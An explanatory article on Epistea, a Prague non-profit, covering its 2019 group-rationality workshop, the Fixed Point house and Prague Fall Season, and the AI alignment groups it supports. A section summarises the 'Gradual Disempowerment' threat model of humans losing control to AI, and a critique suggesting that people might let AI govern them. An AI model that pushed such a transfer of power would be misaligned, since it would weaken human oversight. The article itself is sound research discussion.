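# Epistea: a Prague support organization for AI safety and rationality projects

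## What Epistea is and how it changed from a workshop team into a support organization

Epistea is a non-profit association in Prague that runs and supports projects in rationality, effective altruism and the prevention of human extinction. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), founded it in 2019 with a small group of collaborators to study and teach good reasoning. Irena Kotíková took over in 2022, and under her leadership Epistea became an umbrella organization that provides other people's projects with staff, event organizers and bookkeepers, and can receive grants for them. Funders list the Czech legal entity as Epistea, z.s. (*zapsaný spolek*, or registered association).

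Epistea came out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and working hours. Rationalists, who gather around the online forum LessWrong, study how people can reason with fewer errors. Members of both communities use the word "epistemics" for the habits and methods that lead people to accurate beliefs. Many of them also worry about existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Epistea calls work that lowers those risks "existential security".

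Applied rationality consists of techniques for thinking and deciding better that an instructor can teach in a few days. The best-known organization in the field is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). O'Reilly's *Julia Galef*, a profile of one of CFAR's co-founders, describes CFAR as a non-profit that develops strategies for reasoning and decision-making from cognitive science and runs workshops. Epistea began with group rationality, the less developed subject of how people reason and act well together.

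### The case for teaching groups

When Epistea started, Kulveit was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and a forum profile from those years lists "Epistea Lab" beside two other teaching projects, the European Summer Program on Rationality and the Human-aligned AI Summer School. *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)*, a report the organizers wrote together after their first workshop, is the fullest statement of the new group's aims. The organizers observed that nearly all rationality teaching dealt with how to think clearly alone. They quoted the rationality writer Duncan Sabien, who judged that group rationality was about where individual rationality had been some fifteen years before. Sabien acknowledged a large literature on how groups go wrong and scattered traditions in management, family therapy and politics, but thought group rationality lacked a stock of ready-made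 techniques.

The organizers also argued that people use beliefs to coordinate as well as to keep track of what is true. When everyone on a team professes confidence in a plan, the confidence may be somewhat inflated, but it keeps them working on the same thing. A member who decides to voice only what the evidence supports becomes more accurate but gives up something that helped hold the team together. The organizers thought any aspiring rationalist who decides to "stop bullshitting" would likely lose this way of coordinating. They left open how large the loss is and whether anything can replace it. If they were right, training people one at a time could make some of them worse colleagues, which is a reason to train groups.

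The organizers also listed some better-known problems: groupthink, pluralistic ignorance (most members of a group privately reject a view that each thinks the others hold), and the difficulty of establishing common knowledge (everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it). Instructors had little experience teaching the skills that would help with any of these. The organizers thought this gap mattered especially for effective altruism and work on existential risk, because the problems are too big for one person and the field had, in their view, a history of coordination failures. They gave no examples of those failures, so the claim that group rationality was "important and neglected" rests mostly on their familiarity with the field.

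### The Epistea Summer Experiment

The six-day workshop took place in Prague in the summer of 2019. The team used experiential education, a Czech tradition about forty years old in which people learn through experiences rather than in a classroom. The organizers argued that this method works well for trust and team dynamics, though poorly for advanced mathematics. Several of them had already run such events, some for talented high-school students. They took many of the activities from the Czech Experiential Learning Centre, adapted some, invented a few, and added a handful of ordinary classes to introduce concepts.

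In one role-playing game, participants drew on shared resources that they could exhaust, as in the tragedy of the commons. In another, teams worked through a range of problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged the effort. An exercise called the "trust-o-meter" borrowed from a CFAR technique in which people consult their gut sense of how much an event would surprise them. Participants applied this to social quantities such as trust, aiming to calibrate their gut sense over time. There were also outdoor games, a campfire ritual that the participants prepared themselves, and a class on the Internal Communication Framework (ICF), a new technique for handling inner conflict.

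The workshop was about groups, but it included a technique for one person's inner conflicts, based on the idea that a mind resembles a group whose parts have different goals and pictures of the world and can cooperate or fight. Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann published the first full description of the technique in *Internal communication framework* (2022), three years after the workshop. They credited it to Kulveit, with help from Ammann, and traced it to 2018 and the preparation of the Summer Experiment. That is a little early for a 2019 workshop, but it is plausible because Kulveit's essay on minds made of several agents appeared in December 2018 (GreaterWrong, *Subagents* index page).

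ICF assumes that the mind consists of parts, and that cooperation and kindness work best both among the parts and between each part and the whole person. A second person usually facilitates the session. The practitioner first settles down and notices whatever feels alive at that moment, such as guilt about a project or tension in the neck. They then "unblend" from that part, which means treating it as something separate that can have its own voice, for example by giving it a name or an image. Next, they ask themselves how they now feel about the part. If they feel irritated or afraid, that feeling is another part, and they unblend from it too. They repeat this until only curiosity and kindness remain. Then they let the parts talk, step in if one tries to blackmail another, and close by thanking the parts and making any promises that seem right. Hadshar and Ammann admitted that many sessions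 never reach the conversation, but did not count that as failure.

Readers disagreed about how new this was. ICF borrows unblending from Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy that also treats the mind as a set of parts, and one experienced reader of the 2022 post thought ICF was ordinary Internal Family Systems practice without the therapeutic moves. A defender of ICF replied that Internal Family Systems starts from a typology of parts, while ICF starts from the general idea that agents can contain other agents and the question of what that would be like from the inside. A third commenter pointed out that "parts work" was already a name for what the two share. The only evidence that the technique helps anyone is testimony. By 2022 the developers had shared it with roughly 60 to 80 people, and they warned against taking the parts too literally. One reader called it the only technique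 of its kind that had ever worked for them. Another worried that it might permanently fragment a person whose personality was loosely integrated.

The evidence for the workshop as a whole is similar. In a survey at the end of the event, half of the participants rated two of the coordination games "extremely useful to improve external coordination". All participants said they would now feel comfortable asking more people for help with a rationality-related task, about eight more on average, though the organizers called this estimate imprecise. The European Summer Program on Rationality later reused some of the activities successfully. On this basis the team considered the workshop successful, but noted that the sample was small. They reported the share of satisfied participants without the headcount, so "half" could be only a few people.

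The selection of participants is a bigger problem than their number. The organizers had invited people who already had experience with applied rationality, mostly CFAR alumni and members of Kocherga, a rationalist hub in Moscow. This was sensible, because a clumsy first encounter can put people off an idea for good, and experimental introspection can unsettle people prone to mental health problems. But such a group was likely to enjoy the program whatever its merits, and they answered the questions just as six intense days were ending. By contrast, in CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, 196 people filled in a survey shortly before attending a workshop, which gives a baseline for measuring change. Epistea's organizers promised a second survey to find out what participants had retained over a longer period, but no published results have turned up.

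Two people who were there later commented on the workshop. One, writing for LessWrong's retrospective review of old posts, credited it with a close friend and collaborator they probably wouldn't have met otherwise, and with a bond with a second friend who became a co-founder. The other commented under Epistea's next workshop announcement that they had greatly enjoyed the event but were still "quite skeptical about value of any rationality workshops for EA-inspired work". The two comments don't really conflict. They are thin evidence, but they suggest that the lasting benefit came from the people participants met. It is unknown whether anyone coordinated better afterwards.

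The organizers acknowledged several mistakes. They scheduled the workshop back-to-back with the Human-aligned AI Summer School so that people could attend both, and called the result a "logistical nightmare". They overestimated the participants' stamina, and preparing some activities at the last minute took energy they needed to run the event.

### The pause and the rebuilding

Epistea planned to keep teaching in 2020. That February, Nora Ammann's *Epistea Workshop Series* (2020) announced the first of three European workshops. It was to run for three and a half days near Oxford in mid-May, cost £400, and focus on improving epistemics and habits of belief formation. The workshop was more conventional than the Summer Experiment, and its subject had moved back toward the individual. Then the pandemic stopped the workshops, and most of the original staff moved on to other projects.

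In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that could receive and administer money for projects she was planning. Kulveit had an organization, Epistea, whose staff had mostly left. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization* (2023), the two therefore decided to rebuild it as an umbrella for a wide range of projects in epistemics and existential security, with Kotíková in charge. Epistea was already four years old when the post appeared in May 2023, so "new" in the title applies only to its purpose.

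Epistea originally existed to teach and research group rationality. By 2023 it still valued epistemics, but as a criterion for choosing which projects to help. Its team wrote that good action in sensitive areas, such as reducing existential risk, often follows from good epistemics, and that they particularly wanted to support work in this direction. A service organization can hold that view without testing it, and the announcement doesn't address the 2019 question of how truth-seeking affects coordination.

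The team offered four services:

- fiscal sponsorship, which covers payments, accounting and overall finances
- administrative and operational support, such as travel, accommodation, reimbursements and visas
- organization of conferences, retreats and workshops
- ad hoc operational help

They worked mainly in person in Prague, took on projects worldwide, and recommended themselves especially to projects in the European Union.

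Epistea's projects fall into two groups, and the difference affects who deserves credit for what. It started and runs some of them itself. In 2023 these were Fixed Point, a coworking and community house in Prague; the Prague Fall Season, an autumn program of events and visits; and the Epistea Residency within that season. Others have leaders and aims of their own, and Epistea supplies whatever mixture of staff, know-how, infrastructure and financial administration they need. The 2023 announcement names three:

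- the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which does alignment research in Prague
- Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a research fellowship organization
- the Human-aligned AI Summer School, a short course on alignment

Research from ACS is the work of ACS, in other words, even where Epistea's staff booked the flights.

Each of the three projects that Epistea supported in 2023 had a tie to someone from its workshop years. AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview podcast, introduced Kulveit as co-founder and principal investigator of ACS. The old forum profile already listed the summer school among Kulveit's projects. Ammann, who had helped with ICF and announced the Oxford workshop, co-founded PIBBSS and led it from 2021, as Ammann wrote in *New Executive Team & Board*. The early team had moved into research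 and training, and the rebuilt Epistea did part of the administrative work for the projects they had gone on to create.

Kulveit's name does not appear in the staff list of May 2023. Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors, without a note of who was which:

| Area of work | People in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Programs, chiefly the Prague Fall Season | Jana Meixnerová (head) |
| Operations | Viktorie Havlíčková (head), Linh Dan Leová (associate) |
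| Facilities, chiefly Fixed Point | Martin Hrádela (manager) |
| Interior design | Karin Neumanová |
| User experience | Jan Šrajhans |
| Special projects | František Drahota, Jiří Nádvorník |

None of these is a research or teaching post. The team's advertised experience was also in operations, and included CFAR workshops and alumni reunions, the effective altruism conference EAGxPrague, the first Prague Fall Season in 2022, running Fixed Point, and dozens of smaller events. No later list of Epistea's staff, leadership or board has turned up, so these names are confirmed only for May 2023. Finding the current officers would require asking Epistea or checking the Czech register of associations.

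## Fixed Point, the Prague Fall Season and the Epistea Residency

Epistea's most ambitious project of its own is the Prague Fall Season. A season brings many people with related interests to one city for about three months to share a workplace and attend one another's events. Epistea ran the first from September to December 2022 at Fixed Point, a house it had just opened in Prague. Epistea later called the format "a new model for global movement building".

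A season lasts much longer than a conference, which usually takes a weekend. A permanent hub stays open all year and mostly serves people who live nearby or are willing to move. Trajectory Labs, for example, has run an office in Toronto since January 2025 for about 30 people working on AI safety, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In a fellowship, organizers choose participants and give them mentors and a task. The Prague season had a somewhat similar program at its center, the Epistea Residency, but most of the people who came in 2022 were not residents.

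### The argument for a season

The organizers argued on the season's website, Prague Fall Season (2022), that people who work near one another find more chances to collaborate. Big effective altruism conferences in London and San Francisco already create some of these chances, because visitors arrange extra meetings while everyone is in town. But the conferences end after a few days, nobody tells visitors clearly that staying longer is worthwhile, and there is little infrastructure for those who stay.

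Many people have reasons to stay where they live and don't want to move to a hub permanently. The organizers argued that people could keep their homes and still get the benefits of a hub if everyone agreed on a place and a few months of the year to gather there. They called Prague's autumn events a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it.

The argument also depends on people getting most of a hub's benefits within the first few months, a premise the organizers did not defend. People make new acquaintances quickly, but trust, shared habits and joint projects may take a year or more, in which case a season would provide only the early benefits. And if several hubs each pay people to leave the others, they move people around without bringing more of them together. Hubs could avoid this by taking turns, and the organizers did hope that other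 cities would hold their own seasons, such as the San Francisco Bay Area in winter. They also thought seasons might reduce air travel, though that would happen only if people combined several trips into one long stay instead of adding another flight.

### Fixed Point

The season took place at Fixed Point, a five-floor villa at Koperníkova 6, next to Grébovka park. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) lists up to 50 desks, meeting rooms, call booths, a common room for events of up to 60 people, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a garden. A guesthouse beside the villa slept ten. The name comes from mathematics, where a fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. Epistea chose it because theorems about fixed points appear in almost every field that people in the house work on.

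The house was subsidized at first, but in May 2023 Epistea was moving it to paid membership. Members paid 880 euros a month for a personal desk, 24-hour access, lunches, snacks, use of the meeting rooms and help from the staff. Epistea based the price on the monthly cost of running the house. Fifty members at full price would bring in 44,000 euros a month, the maximum possible income from the desks. Actual income was almost certainly lower, because Epistea offered discounts case by case and financial aid to students, people with unstable incomes and irregular visitors. Thirty members at full price would bring in 26,400 euros, and fifty at half price would bring in 22,000.

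Epistea did not publish the running costs or the number of members it had assumed when it set the price, so the sum doesn't show how full the house had to be to break even. A season fills a building for about three months, but the bills continue all year. Epistea said in the same post that it was looking for long-term funding so that it could keep offering aid and improve the space. The guesthouse was unlikely to make up a shortfall, because the staff had set its rates to cover its own expenses. An undated price list from Fixed Point gives these rates as about 30 to 47 euros a night for one person, for stays of up to three weeks.

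### The 2022 pilot

The fullest account of the first season comes second-hand, from lecture notes on *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a talk that Epistea's leader, Irena Kotíková, gave at the EAGxBerlin conference in 2023. According to the notes, the team decided on the season in May 2022, just after the EAGxPrague conference, and opened it that September. Visitors had liked Prague, and Kotíková wanted an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that people from mainland Europe could reach more easily. Funding also seemed to be available, particularly from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, during the season.

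Attendance figures vary with who is counted. When it announced the second season, Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors. In a post about the house published the same day, it wrote that 350 people had visited the space. Both can be right if the larger number includes residents and people from Prague. Kotíková's figures, as the notes give them, were 27 residents, about 150 visitors whom the team had tracked, and 357 people in the season's Slack, a chat workspace. The 350 looks like a rounded version of the Slack figure, in which case it may include people who never entered the house. At the busiest time, 55 to 60 people were there at once, more than the number of desks.

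The residents worked on animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and several other subjects. Some arrived with a project, while others were still looking for one. Epistea gave them housing, office space, a retreat and a coaching program. There were more than 70 events, including AI Safety Camp and a retreat for people who build effective altruism groups in Eastern Europe.

The main attraction was a series of rationality workshops. CFAR had planned four between late September and late November, though the last was still unconfirmed when it advertised them. *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025), a short history written for CFAR's website, reports that all four took place. They drew 137 participants, about 34 each. These were CFAR's first regular workshops since the pandemic lockdowns, and its instructors used them to try a new approach. They began by asking what participants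 wanted, instead of treating their problems as "bugs" to fix as earlier workshops had. Kingsley called the series successful because participants and staff learned a good deal and because it revived CFAR's public teaching.

The pilot partly supports the claim that conferences are too short. Residents stayed 9.2 weeks on average, so some people did want a longer visit. But the program offered a stipend and covered travel and accommodation, which made a long stay an easy choice. The most popular part of the season was the CFAR workshops, four-and-a-half-day retreats in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, which people could have attended without staying on.

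It is harder to tell whether people gained from working side by side. One participant in the 2022 season commented under Epistea's post about the house that Fixed Point was "by far, the best office space" they had been to, and praised the park, the cheap restaurants and the cheesecake. The comment doesn't mention any work that came out of the visit. Kotíková found it hard to keep the place intellectually stimulating for such a varied and changing crowd, which took active effort beyond providing the building.

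Nobody published figures on where visitors came from or whether they had considered moving to a hub, so the premise about the cost of moving rests on common sense and a few individual cases. One case is the commenter who liked the cheesecake, who has since become a "research nomad" and works from different places.

The evidence on the last premise, that a few months capture most of the gain, is not encouraging. Kotíková observed that in an ordinary local group, a stable core of members builds shared norms over years. A season starts with strangers from many countries and ends before such norms can form on their own. She advised future organizers to write down the rules beforehand, from cleaning schedules to how people should treat each other, and thought her team had been lucky to avoid serious trouble. Residents wanted more guidance on what was expected of them.

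Some of the difficulties were specific to the first year, when the team was launching the season, the house and the rebuilt organization at the same time. The need to build a common culture would recur every autumn, when new visitors arrived. Epistea has not published a count of how many people who met at the season were still working together a year later.

### The 2023 season and its residency

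For 2023, Epistea narrowed the season mainly to existential security, epistemics and rationality. It asked visitors to cover at least part of the cost of the house, though it offered aid in some cases, and invited outside organizers to bring their own events. It did not say whether the tighter terms were related to the collapse of FTX.

The residency changed more than the season did. In 2022 the organizers recommended it to remote workers who wanted a change of scenery, people starting a project and people with a big decision to make, but in 2023 they wanted teams with a plan.

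| | 2022 residency | 2023 residency |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Many causes within effective altruism | Rationality, epistemics and "civilizational sanity" |
| Form | A place for each resident, with or without a project | Teams of three to five |
| Length | Up to three months | Ten weeks, 18 September to 25 November |
| Minimum work | None stated | 20 hours a week |
| Result required | None stated | A project output or major milestone |
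| Money | Stipend, travel and accommodation | Undecided when applications opened |

The residency now came with more obligations and a promise of less money. The firmer structure does address the residents' complaint about unclear expectations, and Epistea wrote that it had revised its support after feedback from the pilot.

Epistea's call for applications, *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023), describes the planned program. Teams applied in writing by 24 July, and the organizers interviewed the promising ones. People without a team could also apply, and the organizers would suggest teammates. In exceptional cases someone could take part alone. The 20 to 30 people chosen would work at Fixed Point on projects they had proposed. The minimum commitment was half-time, so they could keep at least part of their regular jobs. By the end, each team had to produce something, such as a paper, a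 course, a software tool or a workshop.

In return, the teams got an office, daily lunch, help with flights and housing, and mentors from their field. The tentative mentors were Anna Salamon, Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann, Eli Tyre, Gavin Leech, Raymond Douglas and Damon Sasi. Kulveit and Ammann had both worked on Epistea's original teaching. Epistea compared the residency to PIBBSS and to SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.

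Funding was the weak point, because the organizers said only that they would "possibly" pay for travel, accommodation and salaries. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to fund part of the program, but teams would have to apply to CFAR separately, and other funders had not yet decided. Epistea told people who couldn't come without funding to apply anyway and wait for news in late July, less than two months before the start. The residency also put pressure on the house's budget, since thirty residents would need 30 of the 50 desks for ten weeks of the busiest season. If no funder paid for those desks, Epistea would have only 20 left to sell.

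The suggested topics included a new theory of applied rationality based on geometric rationality and active inference. Geometric rationality replaces the ordinary averages of decision theory with geometric ones, and active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which organisms act to make their predictions come true. Another topic was an AI assistant for "double crux", a CFAR method in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Teams could also look for ways to protect people from ideologies that take over their thinking, or write simple explanations of the AI transition for the public.

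One topic in the residency call was how groups could coordinate without relying on false beliefs. The organizers of the 2019 workshop had similarly worried about teams held together by inflated confidence. Epistea had therefore kept its founding question but was now asking other people to answer it.

### Is this the best use of people who worry about AI?

Epistea held the residency because it believed that many potential problems in the transition to powerful AI come down to how clearly people think, above all in groups. It also said that work on new methods had slowed markedly, and that the LessWrong and applied rationality communities had lately focused mostly on direct work on AI risk.

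Members of those communities had that focus because, if powerful AI is coming soon and nobody knows how to make it safe, a capable person should arguably work on that problem before developing new discussion techniques. Better group reasoning might take decades to spread, which may be too late to help alignment researchers.

A reasonable defense of the residency is that alignment research helps only if companies and governments act on it, and they decide in groups. If most people at a company privately doubt that a new system is safe, but each assumes the others are confident, the company may release it anyway, however good the technical research is. The residency also took little of the field's time. Thirty people working 20 hours a week for ten weeks is 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and the rules allowed projects that served both rationality and alignment.

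The reply shows that group reasoning matters, but not that a ten-week program can improve it, which is the main point in dispute. Epistea took the slowdown in research as a sign of neglect, which would mean that a small effort could achieve a lot. But researchers may have slowed down because they had tried the promising ideas and found little that worked. The thin results of the 2019 workshop are consistent with either explanation.

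A commenter on LessWrong raised a related worry about a known failure in rationality training, in which programs keep teaching without ever checking their methods against reality. The commenter asked for concrete evidence that participants came out stronger and that the result held for others. Another commenter agreed about the danger but thought that demanding quick, visible results would also eliminate valuable things. This second commenter had become better at taking a moral stand while people were yelling, but could not trace the improvement to any single cause.

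A third commenter thought two months was too short a period to test. In their experience, methods that work tend to raise a person's rate of growth in something hard to measure, for example from 15 percent a year to 80 percent. At those rates, the slower person would grow by about 2 percent in two months and the faster one by about 10, a gap that a rough measure could easily miss. After three years, the slower one would be at about 1.5 times the starting level and the faster one at 5.8 times, a gap that almost anyone should be able to see. The argument is therefore a good reason to measure later, but not to skip measuring. Someone in the same thread asked which other signals would show that the program was useful, and nobody seems to have answered.

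### After the summer of 2023

Shortly before the season began, Epistea (2023) was expecting 30 residents. It also invited short-term visitors to Fixed Point, though it had no money to support them. Two people asked under the post where to find a list of events, and no reply appears there. The second season also lacked the first one's main attraction, CFAR's regular workshops. Kingsley wrote in September 2025 that CFAR had taught no regular workshops in Czechia since the ones in 2022.

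No list of the 2023 teams has turned up, nor has a retrospective or any paper, course or tool that credits the residency. It is also unclear how many of the 30 expected residents came. Former residents may have published their work without mentioning Epistea, and some projects, such as a private workshop, would leave little trace online. But the program required every team to produce something, so the lack of visible results is more surprising than it would be for the looser 2022 residency. The evidence of results from 2022 consists of Kingsley's favorable verdict on the CFAR workshops, Kotíková's reflections and praise from a visitor.

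No announcement of a season after 2023 has turned up either. Epistea's EA Forum profile lists both Fixed Point and the Prague Fall Season as its projects, but it is undated and may be old. It is therefore unknown whether the house is still open.

Hostačov's *An open residency*, a similar project in Czechia, invited people working on AI, governance and philosophy of technology to spend three weeks together in July 2026. Its organizers hoped something more coherent would form than usually does at a conference. They mentioned no connection with Epistea.

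## The Prague alignment groups that Epistea supports

Epistea also supports two alignment groups in Prague that have their own leaders, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) and the Human-aligned AI Summer School. Epistea helps with administration, while ACS chooses its research questions and the school's organizers choose the syllabus and speakers. Epistea did not say in its 2023 announcement which services each group received.

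Epistea is on record as providing one service to ACS, fiscal sponsorship of a 2025 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on grants, supported ACS with about $706,000 that year. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's entry, *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group*, lists Epistea, z.s. as the charity that received the money. A non-profit had supported ACS from its start in 2022. ACS's founders didn't name the non-profit, but it was probably Epistea, which one of them had also co-founded and was helping to rebuild that year. It is unclear whether ACS also uses Epistea's event staff or has desks at Fixed Point.

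Less is known about Epistea's support for the school. The 2023 announcement doesn't confirm that Epistea helps with event organization, though that would be the obvious service to provide. The school's calls for applications in 2025 and 2026 don't mention Epistea.

### The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group

Jan Kulveit founded ACS after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, and he and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed its original core. The group is part of the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University, a small institute whose experts work in fields ranging from statistical physics to cultural anthropology. The center's undated page *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists Kulveit as the research area's coordinator, along with five other contributors, including Gavenčiak and Nora Ammann.

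According to its founding announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group wanted a university for access to experts in other fields, critics who would hold it to good academic norms, and students who could write a thesis with the group. It also wanted a non-profit, which gave it more flexibility and let it pay competitive salaries.

ACS studies what happens when many people, companies, governments and AI systems with different goals affect one another, whereas much alignment research starts from the simple case of one AI system that should do what one person wants. ACS calls the boundary between any two of these parties an "alignment interface", and expects problems at one interface to spill over into others. For example, a highly persuasive AI could obey its developer perfectly and still disrupt a country's politics.

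One commenter under the announcement disagreed with these priorities, arguing that the interface between developers and a single AI was "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other, so a group that spread its attention across all the interfaces would neglect the most important one. ACS was betting that researchers can't solve that problem separately and leave the politics for later. The bet looks better if many AI systems of similar strength develop side by side than if one system quickly overpowers the others.

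The founders gave three examples of what they would study. The first was hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the smaller agents inside it, such as a company and its employees. Game theory describes how agents on the same level cooperate or threaten each other, but no equally good mathematics describes how a company tries to make its employees more loyal, or how a movement turns its followers into cultists. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a group decision, but not how the group then changes the individuals. Market models describe influence in both directions, but their traders can do little except bid. Kulveit told AXRP in 2024 that the project was "a bit of a moonshot", because it would require something like a new game theory.

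ACS also asked what it means to align an AI with a person who wants conflicting things. It models the person as a system *H* made of parts *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each with its own wants, plus a rule Σ that combines them. An alignment method *f* takes *H* and produces an AI agent, *A* = *f*(*H*). Suppose two parts of someone mildly want to keep working tonight and a third badly wants to sleep. If Σ is a majority vote, the person wants to work, but if Σ weighs how strongly each part feels, the person wants to sleep. An AI can't serve "the person" without picking a rule. ACS worried that consistent people might be easier for an AI to serve, and that it might therefore start pushing its users to become more consistent. Kulveit had already described the mind as having many parts in Internal Communication Framework, the technique taught at Epistea's 2019 workshop.

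The last example was an ecosystem of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over. The danger is that patterns emerge from the services' interactions and begin to behave as if they had goals nobody chose.

By October 2025 ACS had added more experimental work. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised positions on gradual disempowerment, the psychology and social behavior of language models, and machine-learning experiments to test ideas about both AI psychology and agency. The contracts ran for one to two years, in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and paid $80,000 to $300,000. Kulveit described a small team of polymaths in which anyone could join in anything. The post also listed drawbacks: a lot of travel, no nine-to-five routine, no manager to assign tasks, and subjects that can feel like "staring into the abyss". Some of the research also provides poor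 feedback, so people may work for a long time without learning whether they are right. Kulveit claimed that the group forecasts better than typical superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) but gave no scores. No ACS paper from 2026 has turned up.

### Gradual disempowerment

ACS's main result for a general reader is an argument about how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Kulveit posted the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January 2025 with Raymond Douglas, Ammann and others. A version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called for both technical research and new forms of governance to deal with the risk. The argument goes roughly like this:

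1. Companies and governments treat people fairly well partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs people who work and pay taxes.
2. AI systems gradually learn to do this work, including the work of making decisions, and organizations have good reasons to use them.
3. As organizations need people less, people lose bargaining power. They may still have the vote, but a government that doesn't depend on their labor has less reason to listen.
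4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. Economic power buys political influence, and AI-made culture can change what people want and make it harder for them to organize.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process. Since they need land, energy and other resources to live, they might even die out.

This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so the paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. It offers some ways to slow the process, but according to the paper, nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

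In a 2024 AXRP interview, Kulveit had given an analogy for the third step. Countries that live off oil or diamonds tend to be less democratic, possibly because their rulers depend less on the population. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that countries may turn out better if they build decent institutions before they find the resources. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the analogy as a warning, because today's democracies already have their institutions and might follow Norway's path. But Norway still needs its nurses and engineers. If AI could do nearly all work, governments would depend on their citizens much less than Norway's does now.

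Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also in Prague, published a longer objection, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in August 2026. Jedlička (2026) argues that the paper and similar scenarios treat technology as the main actor and leave people too passive. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas in real societies people also notice a threat and push back by forming movements, changing laws and refusing products. People may also react to what they think AI will do long before it does it, just as customers who wrongly believe that their bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a sudden social break caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from these social reactions as well as from the technology itself.

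This is a strong objection to the idea that the decline will be smooth. It is a weaker objection to the proposed mechanism, because people resist by striking, voting and organizing, which the paper argues will stop working. Resistance could succeed if it came early, while employers and governments still needed people. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight, but doesn't show that people would win it, and a "social singularity" could leave them worse off. The two views may be compatible, since a widely read warning about gradual disempowerment could help set off the resistance.

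A separate critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether people should mind handing decisions to AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear, and rates catastrophes from misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power as about ten times more likely than gradual disempowerment.

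On LessWrong, critics and defenders disagreed mainly about whom the AI systems would serve. One of the paper's authors argued that organizations develop and deploy most AI and serve people less well than they seem to. A critic replied that if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, the advisers would warn people before they gave up too much. That would work only if ordinary people got good advisers and still had enough power to act on the advice. Neither is certain, so the argument deserves attention even from readers who doubt that the decline would be gradual.

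### The Human-aligned AI Summer School

The summer school teaches people with a technical background how to think about alignment. The Human-aligned AI Summer School (2024) invited doctoral students, talented younger students and machine learning researchers who wanted to learn about alignment. It expected them to understand current machine learning already. Over four days they attended lectures, small workshops, discussions and expert panels, which focused more on methods and ways of thinking than on the latest results.

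The format goes back to the first school. A commenter on an attendee's notes, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, compared the school with AI Safety Camp, which took place in Prague that October with many of the same organizers and participants. The school had talks, coffee breaks and university backing, while the camp gave people much more time for their own research.

A school was also held in 2019, alongside Epistea's first workshop. *prg.ai newsletter #25* (2022) gives the dates of the 2022 school. Privacy Salon's event listing, *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, gives no year but probably describes the same school. It names the Center for Theoretical Study as the venue and encourages evolutionary biologists, behavioral economists and physicists to apply, a mix of fields similar to the one ACS draws on. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School's calls for applications (2025, 2026) give details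 of the two latest editions.

| Dates in Prague | Main topics |
|---|---|
| 4–7 August 2022 | Alignment, with an appeal to researchers from other disciplines |
| 17–20 July 2024 (fourth school) | Training and evaluation of language models, interpretability, alignment theory, settings with many agents |
| 22–25 July 2025 (fifth) | Technical alignment, AI strategy and gradual disempowerment, theories of agency |
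| 13–16 July 2026 (sixth) | Old arguments for AI risk, how companies now train models, ways to understand AIs, alignment of whole societies |

According to grant records, the fourth school was for 130 people and the fifth for 120. These may be planned numbers. In late June 2025, a month before it began, the fifth school still had places and money left to help participants with their costs.

The 2025 school had ten confirmed speakers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who spoke remotely, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, Fazl Barez of Oxford, and Kulveit. Most of the others also came from universities or research organizations outside ACS, so students could hear several views of the field. For 2026, the organizers planned to revisit the classic arguments for AI risk and examine how each had held up after a decade of evidence. This is useful for newcomers, who otherwise tend to see the arguments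 presented as either settled or refuted. No report on the 2026 school has turned up, nor has any study of how many former students went on to work in alignment.

### The same people in several roles

Kulveit, who co-founded Epistea and leads ACS, also helps organize the school. According to a forum page for Anna Gajdova, she signed the 2026 call with Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovarik and Kulveit. Two of the four were the original core of ACS. The same page shows that Kulveit and Gajdova announced an experimental workshop on "collective cognition" in March 2025. This topic is close to Epistea's original subject, but it is unclear whether Epistea was involved in the workshop.

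The overlap has practical advantages. A new research group often has trouble finding an organization that understands its work and will hold its money, and Kulveit already had one. The school can introduce promising students to ACS, and ACS can provide lecturers. People who have worked together for years also need fewer contracts and meetings to divide the work.

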